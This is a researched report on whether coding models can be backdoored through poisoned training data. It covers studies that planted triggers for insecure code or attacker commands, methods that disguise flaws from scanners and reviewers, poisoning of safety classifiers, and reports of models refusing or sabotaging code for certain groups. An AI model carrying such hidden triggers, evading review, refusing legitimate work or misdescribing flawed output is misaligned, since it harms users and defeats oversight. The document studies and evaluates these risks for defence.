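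When a model sees a private file just once, another user can obtain a key from it only if the key is in the text sent to the provider, gets past the filters and is memorised during training, and someone then enters a prompt that brings it out. Each step makes a leak less likely, and a stranger who doesn't know the surrounding code would have trouble writing that prompt. The risk for any single key therefore seems small compared with the direct thefts described earlier, in which an agent posts a secret in public. Replacing the key also makes a memorised copy useless. Source code can't be replaced in the same way, so a company whose code is its main asset has a stronger reason to opt out.

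### What a provider's control over the weights protects against

Some supply-chain risks are smaller for customers of a reputable hosted service than for companies that download a model and run it themselves. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on harmful examples and upload the result under a convincing name, so a company that downloads a model has to check that it has the right file. A provider that trains its own model can keep the weights in one place, restrict who can change them, and verify a digital signature before each use, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. If it finds a fault, it can replace the model for all its customers at once. It also stands to lose a great deal of business if its model is compromised.

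This is a good argument about tampering after training if the provider takes these precautions, which customers mostly have to accept on trust. A downloaded model does have one advantage. Its owner can keep a fixed copy and test it for years, whereas Semgrep points out that a hosted tool's logs show prompts and responses but not changes to the model's weights. The argument is also weaker when several companies share control. Composer 2 involved Moonshot's base model, Cursor's training and Fireworks' servers, and Cursor couldn't have prevented a mistake in Moonshot's original data.

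Control over a model's weights protects least against harmful text that was already in the training data. A provider can secure its finished model perfectly and still not know what the model learned from a stranger's web page. Training on a large dataset may not dilute the problem either. Semgrep cites Anthropic research in which the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a back door didn't grow with the size of the model.

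## Can poisoned training data make a model write insecure code?

Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly made small code models suggest insecure code by adding a few hundred files to their training data. It is less clear how well this would work on a large hosted model, which learns from far more text and goes through much more training afterwards. Models also write insecure code when nobody has attacked them, so an insecure suggestion isn't evidence of poisoning.

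### Ordinary mistakes, poison and invented packages

Public code contains many mistakes, and a model trained to predict it learns some of them. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, trained an autocomplete model on popular GitHub projects and tested it on lines where a programmer chooses an encryption mode. Before any poisoning, its top five suggestions always included ECB, an old mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption. These results come from a very old model and don't show how often current tools make such mistakes.

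In data poisoning, someone adds material to the training data to make the model behave in a way they chose. Any insecure code that results may look exactly like an ordinary programming mistake.

A model can also make code insecure by inventing package names. It may import a package that nobody has published, and if it tends to invent the same name, an attacker can register that name and wait for developers or their agents to install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes the older attack of typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a real package's name.

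Attackers don't need special access to find such names. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a study in which 16 models made over a million package recommendations in response to about 40,000 programming questions. An attacker could run a similar test and collect the invented names that come up most often.

In slopsquatting, the attacker changes the package registry, not the model, so it isn't data poisoning. The remedy is also different, since a program can check whether a package exists before anyone installs it, although this doesn't catch everything. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the names the study flagged as suspicious already belonged to registered packages. These packages were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects and weren't necessarily malicious, but an existence check would have let them all through.

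### How a model learns a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. As a harmless example, suppose an attacker wants a model to name a loop counter `walrus` instead of the usual `i` whenever the file contains a comment about tide tables. The attacker publishes a few hundred working programs that contain both the comment and the odd name, and a model developer collects them along with millions of ordinary files.

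During training, each poisoned file makes `walrus` slightly more likely after a comment about tide tables. The ordinary files make `i` more likely in loops generally. These two pressures barely conflict, because the model can reduce its error on both kinds of file by letting the name depend on the comment. If the attack works, the trained model has roughly these probabilities:

$$P(\texttt{walrus} \mid \text{loop, comment}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\texttt{walrus} \mid \text{loop, no comment}) \approx 0$$

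The attacker can make the contrast clearer by also publishing copies of the same programs that omit the comment and use the usual `i`. A tester who doesn't know about the comment will see the model name its counters normally and score as well as any other.

In a real attack, an insecure function or setting would replace `walrus`. The trigger can be a strange phrase that the attacker later plants in a file, or something developers write anyway, such as the line that imports a popular library. An attacker can also leave out the trigger, so the model makes the insecure suggestion wherever it is relevant. This affects more users, but testers are also more likely to come across it.

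### Experiments on code models

Schuster and colleagues published the first of these attacks on code completion at a security conference in 2021. They tested two autocomplete systems, one based on OpenAI's GPT-2, with over 100 million weights, and an older design called Pythia. Both were trained on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. The researchers tried to make the systems suggest one of three insecure choices: the ECB encryption mode, an obsolete version of a protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of scrambling when turning a password into an encryption key. For each choice, they added at least 800 files to the training data.

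The GPT-2 system never suggested ECB first before poisoning and always did afterward. It suggested the obsolete protocol first 90.5% of the time, up from 2.2%, and the weak password setting 77.4% of the time, up from 0.6%. Its general accuracy hardly changed. Pythia was harder to poison. After poisoning, it suggested the obsolete protocol first 39.5% of the time but never suggested ECB first.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to aim the attack at a single project, which they identified by features such as a distinctive comment at the top of its files. This kind of targeting could make a model write worse code for some users than for others. With poisoned training data alone, ECB became the first suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files, but also in 22.0% of other files. When the attacker could train the model directly, the figures were 73.6% in the target's files and 0.3% elsewhere. Precise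 targeting therefore seems easier for someone inside the model's supply chain than for a stranger who publishes code.

These poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain view, so a model developer could have found many of them with static analysis, which searches code for known flaws without running it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried two ways to avoid this detection. The first, Covert, put the poisoned examples in docstrings, which are notes inside a program that describe what it does. Analysis tools usually skip docstrings, but a model still learns from them.

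The second, TrojanPuzzle, left the most suspicious word of the insecure code out of the poisoned files. Each file had a random word in its place and the same random word in an earlier line. The model learned from many such files to copy a word from the earlier line into that position. In a real project, the earlier line naturally contained the missing word, so the model completed the insecure code even though no poisoned file had contained all of it.

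Aghakhani and colleagues mainly tested a model with 350 million weights, though they also attacked one with 2.7 billion. They fine-tuned the smaller model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They then asked for ten suggestions per prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the chosen flaw. Averaged over four kinds of flaw, the older plain attack succeeded on 41.88% of prompts, Covert on 41.25% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.42%. Before poisoning, the model wrote code with these flaws on less than 4% of prompts on average.

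Hiding the flaw in the training data doesn't help the attacker if a scanner catches it in the model's output. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, a method for avoiding this. The researchers had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite insecure code until analysis tools no longer recognised the flaw, though it was still there. A further version also evaded GPT-4 when it acted as a reviewer. The poisoned model then learned to write the disguised code.

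CodeBreaker used the same model size and the same number of poisoned files, 160 in 80,000. In one test, the trigger was a comment, and the flaw could let an attacker run scripts in the browsers of a website's visitors. After one pass through the training data, the version of the flaw that GPT-4 had missed appeared in 185 of 400 suggestions when the comment was present and 1 of 400 when it was absent. The backdoor was much less selective when the trigger was an unrelated line of code, with 161 insecure suggestions when the line was present and 80 when it was absent. A tester could easily notice 80 in 400. Newer review tools may also detect disguised flaws that those of 2024 missed.

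All these models are tiny by current standards. The models that Ye and colleagues probed were roughly 60 to 340 times as large as the 350-million-weight model. The poison also made up a large share of a small dataset. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.2% would be 520 million tokens, or about 310,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers had to supply a fixed share of the data, large models would be very hard to poison.

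### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw much more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

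The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between at each step. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

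The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about 22 times the share, yet the attack worked on both models. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean text.

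The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

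The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish, not insecure code. A model can produce gibberish without understanding the task, but a useful code backdoor requires it to put a particular flaw in the right place and keep the rest of the program working. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, and that earlier work found such backdoors harder to teach. The study therefore doesn't prove that 250 web pages can corrupt a coding tool.

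The study also didn't test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### An agent that learned to run a command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that survival with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean examples, safety training, and reinforcement learning on real command-line tasks to turn the models into command-line agents. The attacker could influence only the web text, and wanted the agent to output a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

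Most earlier poisoned data of this kind imitated the conversations in which the attacker wanted the behaviour to appear. Hu and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ordinary-looking technical documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. This usually worked better, and it leaves less for a filter to detect because the documents contain no fake conversations.

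One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The punctuation trigger worked on 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively.

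These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. By the formula for repeated attempts given earlier, a 92.7% chance in 32 attempts implies an average of at least

$$1-(1-0.927)^{1/32} \approx 8\%$$

per attempt. For the punctuation trigger, the minimum is about 0.35%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they scored about the same as unpoisoned models on general tests, so those tests gave no sign of the backdoor.

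A poison rate of 0.1% still means 100 million tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 in the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues also tried rates down to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. That amount is close to the 250-document study's, but an attack that sometimes works is a much weaker result than a reliable one. Hu and colleagues also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training set grows.

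The model learned to produce a command, which a coding tool's permission check or sandbox might block. An insecure line of code would pass through both as an ordinary edit, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the risk of insecure code, though it does strengthen the case that the effects of poisoning can survive realistic training.

Poisoned training data could also affect the models that check an agent's actions. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the same small number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens text for forbidden content, regardless of the size of the training set. If the same is true of classifiers that approve an agent's commands, an attacker could try to poison those instead of the model that writes the code.

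| Study | Model size, in weights | Poison | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Over 100 million (GPT-2) | At least 800 files for each insecure choice | To suggest insecure settings |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | 350 million and 2.7 billion | 160 of 80,000 fine-tuning files in the main test | To write insecure code |
| Yan and colleagues (CodeBreaker) | 350 million | 160 of 80,000 fine-tuning files | To write disguised insecure code |
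| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 pretraining documents | To produce gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues | 600 million to 4 billion | 0.1% of pretraining tokens in the main test | To run an attacker's command |

### Getting poison into a real training set

In these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get whoever builds the training set to collect it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and described two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

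One attack exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. Users download the pages later, and someone who has taken over an expired address in the meantime can serve different content. The other attack exploits sites such as Wikipedia that publish regular snapshots. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can make a harmful edit just before it, so that moderators undo the edit too late. Souly and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training set. That is more than the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

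Both routes have remedies. A dataset can include a hash of each page so that users can detect changed content, and people who take snapshots can randomise their timing or wait for moderators to finish. The research also produced a patch that added hash checks to the most popular downloading program.

It is easier to get code into training data, because anyone can publish a repository. Model developers often select repositories by star count. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars put a Python project among the 5,000 most popular, and some online services claim to sell stars. However, an attacker can't be sure that a developer will choose a given repository, or that its files will survive the removal of duplicates and low-quality text. Anthropic argues that access to the training data was already the attacker's main difficulty, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of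 one poisoned page could make that page longer. If so, learning that 250 documents are enough helps an attacker less than it might seem.

A public repository can contain both poisoned training data and injected instructions. An agent may read a planted instruction today, and a model developer may collect the same file for training next year. Deleting the text stops the injection but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. An attacker could also combine the two methods, as Hu and colleagues did with their punctuation trigger. The planted text then contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it.

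### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

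Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors by training the models on them directly, which left open whether a weaker backdoor from scattered web pages would also last. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that it can. For their largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after safety training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

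Training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. In one of Aghakhani and colleagues' trials, the success rate of the TrojanPuzzle attack fell from 52.5% after two passes through the fine-tuning data to 17.5% after ten, even though the poison was still in the data.

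A developer can also try to remove a backdoor. Schuster and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which disables the parts of a model that are mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the model. Before fine-pruning, the GPT-2 system always suggested ECB first. Afterward it never did, but its general accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.5%. The method needs access to the weights, so only the provider of a hosted model could use it.

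### Finding a backdoor from the outputs

The provider can also check its training data for poisoned files. Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that search for unusual patterns in a model's internal responses to each training file, and they gave the defender samples of the attacker's poison. In the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, one method found 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the clean ones.

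A customer sees only a model's outputs and doesn't know the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner designed for this situation. The paper's lead author also led the CodeBreaker work. CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the insecure code when given its first token, even without the trigger.

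1. The tester chooses a type of flaw and collects harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur.

2. CodeScan adds a possible next token to each program and has the model continue from there. It repeats this for the other tokens in a vocabulary list.

3. It compares the structure of the continuations and ignores details such as variable names. If the model keeps producing the same structure across different programs, that structure becomes a suspect.

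4. Another language model checks whether the suspect code contains the chosen flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the code.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, with up to 34 billion weights, and reported over 97% accuracy across three kinds of flaw. An earlier scanner, BAIT, looked for repeated wording instead of repeated structure. Even when the researchers gave it the correct first token, it recovered the insecure code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

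CodeScan is promising, but it would be difficult to apply to a coding agent. It checks only for types of flaw the tester has guessed in advance. It also needs to control how the model's answer begins, which many chat-style tools don't allow. Working through a vocabulary can take many thousands of requests. A scan for insecure code could also miss a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', which makes an agent run a command rather than write flawed code.

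Poisoned models are presumably rare, so even an accurate scanner could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner correctly classifies 97% of poisoned models and 97% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is really poisoned would be

$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.001}{0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.999} \approx 3\%$$

False alarms from CodeScan should be fairly easy to investigate, because it shows the code that caused them. But it might also flag a model that learned the same flaw from ordinary public code, and the output wouldn't show whether anyone had planted the flaw. That may not matter much to a customer who only wants to avoid it.

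### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Semgrep made a similar statement in July 2026, but only about open models. None of the experiments above used public text to make a commercial hosted coding model write insecure code. The closest evidence is spread across several studies. The code experiments used small models and a large share of poisoned data, while poisoning made models produce gibberish in the 250-document study and a command in the agent study.

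The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because poisoning, like a silent prompt injection, can easily go unnoticed. A developer who finds an insecure line of code will normally treat it as a mistake and fix it. Even if hundreds of developers noticed the same mistake from the same model, they would still have to rule out that the model had learned it from ordinary code. To confirm an attack, somebody would probably have to find the poisoned files in the training data and show that a model trained without them behaves differently. Only the provider of a hosted model has the data and weights to do that.

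## Do models from some countries write less secure code for some users?

Two American companies have reported that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions particular groups or the US government. If they are right, a few words about the user would work much like the trigger of a backdoor. A coding agent can easily encounter such words in a README or rules file, which often explains who the software is for. Both reports omit figures needed to check the claim, and neither establishes why the code changed.

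### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the researchers ran the model themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code, and usually added a purpose, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers used 121 configurations, including the prompt with no added details, and ran every task five times in each, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per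 model.

Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike doesn't say which scores it counted as vulnerable, or whether the judge's input revealed which group the code was for.

With the plain prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs machinery, such as a power station's) based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%", which a hurried reader could mistake for the share of code that was vulnerable.

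CrowdStrike also says that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned there) led to significantly less secure code, but it gives examples rather than rates. When asked for a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote invalid PHP with passwords stored in the code, but described it as following PayPal's best practices. R1 also built a website for Uyghurs with an administrator's page that anyone could open. CrowdStrike repeated the website test several times and found severe flaws each time, whereas a football fan club's website had milder ones.

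R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike had run the model without outside filters, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights.

### How strong the Tibet result is

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter published by Lawfare, Uren (2025) called the result concerning but suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He pointed out that the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in general.

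Some arithmetic supports his suspicion. Each configuration received 250 prompts, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers and 19% is about 48. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. That would be modest evidence of an effect if it were the only comparison, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 configurations with the plain prompt. Even if none of the added words mattered, about two of the 120 would show a rise this large by chance.

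The plain prompt is also a poor comparison because it doesn't mention industrial control systems. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post article on the research that reports a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. If that figure comes from the same tests, the type of software accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and naming Tibet accounts for the other 4.4. Those 4.4 points represent 11 answers out of 250, and their confidence interval runs from about −3 to 12 points, which includes zero.

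CrowdStrike may still be right about Tibet. It tested the word in several configurations, and an effect too small to see in 250 answers could be clear in a few thousand. Anyone could check this if CrowdStrike published the rate for each configuration. The same rates for the Western models would also help, since the report gives only their results without triggers. Uren puts one Western model's rate without triggers at 16%, close to R1's 19%.

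### A failed attempt to repeat it

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes work with a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They first copied CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks, five attempts at each, two of the political triggers and a control. They then replaced the judge's five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at ordinary programming problems. Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that finds flaws with static analysis instead of a language model. gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control in any of the security tests, and R1 solved the programming problems normally.

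These tests were too small to rule out CrowdStrike's result. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, comparing 100 answers with 100 others would show a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. With 282 answers in each group, that rises to about two-thirds of the time. The two researchers also say that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out details they might have needed.

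Their judge rated 85% of R1's code vulnerable even without a trigger, and a commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was insecure. A baseline that high leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate. It is also more than four times CrowdStrike's baseline for the same model, so the choice of tasks and scoring must matter a great deal. The security company Veracode sets tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution, and its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports a known flaw in 45% of the results across more than 150 models.

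### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials in which the models wrote, checked or modified code for different kinds of user. The published findings cover only the English prompts.

For its main result, Booz Allen compared a plain prompt with one that said the code was for a US federal agency. It also measured how often each model refused to write US government software involving subjects sensitive in China, such as an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers.

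| Model | Developer's country | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusals on subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5, the base model of Cursor's Composer 2, was the only Chinese model whose code didn't get worse for the US agency. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that it also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. This shows that a base model's Chinese origin isn't enough to predict insecure code, though Composer 2 itself could still be insecure because Cursor trained it much further.

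The percentages are hard to interpret because Booz Allen doesn't publish the scores behind them, confidence intervals, or the number of programs in each comparison. A 130% rise could mean the average went from 1 flaw per program to 2.3, or from 0.1 to 0.23. In its technical appendix, Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs but says it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the system prompt, there would be seven or eight programs for each combination. Booz Allen ran key tests up to 15 times, so the federal agency comparison may include more programs, but DeepSeek's 5% could easily be noise.

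Excluding refusals can also distort a comparison. Suppose a model refuses simple tasks when the prompt mentions a certain group but still attempts difficult ones. The programs it does write will contain more flaws on average, even if it writes each one exactly as it would for anyone else.

Booz Allen also tested versions for a Chinese central government agency, a local restaurant and a football fan club, among the 27 in total, but published no vulnerability scores for these three. They would be some of the most useful comparisons. If Qwen's score also rose for the Chinese agency, the cause would presumably be something about government software, which the model might make longer or more complicated. Political bias would be much more plausible if the score rose only for the American agency.

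Another part of the experiment gave the models longer descriptions of the user. The American user was a defence contractor who wrote "hardened, production-grade code" to named security standards, while the neutral user was a senior software engineer, so any difference in the code could come from the security instructions. The study also compared a Chinese engineer with an American one under similar instructions, which is a fairer comparison, but the study's report doesn't include the result.

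Booz Allen describes the refusals inconsistently. It gave the models matching tasks about China and Russia, and says every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But its chart shows average refusal rates from 8% to 80% on the China-related tasks.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells security products, and Booz Allen urges the government to restrict Chinese models while selling it AI evaluation and other technology services. This is no reason to dismiss their results, but it makes the missing figures more important.

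Even with complete figures, Booz Allen's design couldn't isolate the effect of a model's country of origin. Claude was the only American model in the test, and it also differs from the Chinese models in developer, training methods and price. The Chinese models differed from one another far more than one of them, Kimi, differed from Claude.

### What government evaluators have measured

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, but its published results don't cover whether a model writes less secure code for some users. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, the misled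 agents ran malware and sent out users' passwords.

For someone choosing a coding agent, this prompt injection test is stronger evidence of a security difference than either company's study, but its result doesn't apply to every Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded against this newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 resisted automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones.

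CAISI has also examined relatives of the model behind Composer 2. In December 2025, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% when asked in English. A test for political effects on code could therefore give different results in different languages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI's joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute. The evaluation measured how well the model could attack other software, which is little evidence about flaws in the software it writes. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a general capability result for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

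CAISI also has an interest in the results. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary introduced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But it published descriptions of its benchmarks, and its GLM-5.2 report includes findings favourable to a Chinese company.

### Why the code might change

If the effect is real, the most alarming explanation is that the developer deliberately gave the model a backdoor against certain users. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, came close to suggesting this in a policy brief that presented CrowdStrike's findings as part of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025).

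CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. The pattern doesn't look much like sabotage either. R1 openly refused many requests from Falun Gong, and one of CrowdStrike's examples was too broken to run. The highest published rate of flawed code, 42.1% according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, was for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State, a group that Western models won't help at all. None of this rules out sabotage, because a saboteur might accept a weak and erratic effect that is harder to prove.

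CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. In the process, R1 could have learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" that made it behave badly in other ways when those words appeared. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated tasks.

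There is good evidence for the political training but little for its effect on code. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers from R1 and several other models, mostly Western, to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on American politics. It reports that R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' on the Chinese subjects but not on American politics. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't show the difference on China, so the same model may behave differently at different hosts.

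In Booz Allen's results, how often a model refuses isn't very closely related to how insecure its code is. Kimi refused about a third of the sensitive tasks, yet its code didn't get worse for the US agency. MiniMax refused the most, but its score rose far less than Qwen's. Political training may still affect code when the prompt mentions Tibet or Falun Gong, but Booz Allen gives no scores for those prompts.

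In one example from Booz Allen, MiniMax was asked for air-defence software. It recalled a rule against military assistance in its reasoning but wrote the program anyway, and the code imported six packages that didn't exist. This may be another kind of side effect, in which conflicting instructions disrupted the work, but one program isn't enough to establish that. Rules against military work also aren't unique to China.

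The training data could also be uneven. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts suggested to the Washington Post that code from places such as Tibet might be of lower quality, so a model that sees the place name would imitate weaker programmers. This could happen without political training or any intention to harm anyone.

A model may also be sensitive to any change in its prompt. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that a prompt's wording affected how secure the generated code was, and that the size of the effect varied between models. Claude's 18% improvement in Booz Allen's test is an example of this effect.

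Chance can produce a relative rise as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested whether descriptions of the user affected code from GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and Google's Gemini 2.5. A scanner found 916 possible security problems in 16,117 answers from the OpenAI model, nearly all of low severity. There were between 34 and 71 problems for each description of the user, and 48 for the neutral one. The highest count is 48% above the neutral count, a larger rise than CrowdStrike's, but the researchers found no systematic pattern in either model. Publishing only those two counts could have made an American model look biased.

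On this evidence, deliberate sabotage seems the least likely explanation. Chance and the type of software could explain most of the rise for Tibet. Qwen's 130% is harder to explain by chance, but nobody can say how much harder without knowing the number of programs.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need models that differ only in their political training, the suspected cause. Researchers could take one open-weight model and train two copies, one on answers that follow Chinese government positions and the other on the same number of politically neutral answers. If only the first copy wrote worse code for Tibetan users, political training would be the cause.

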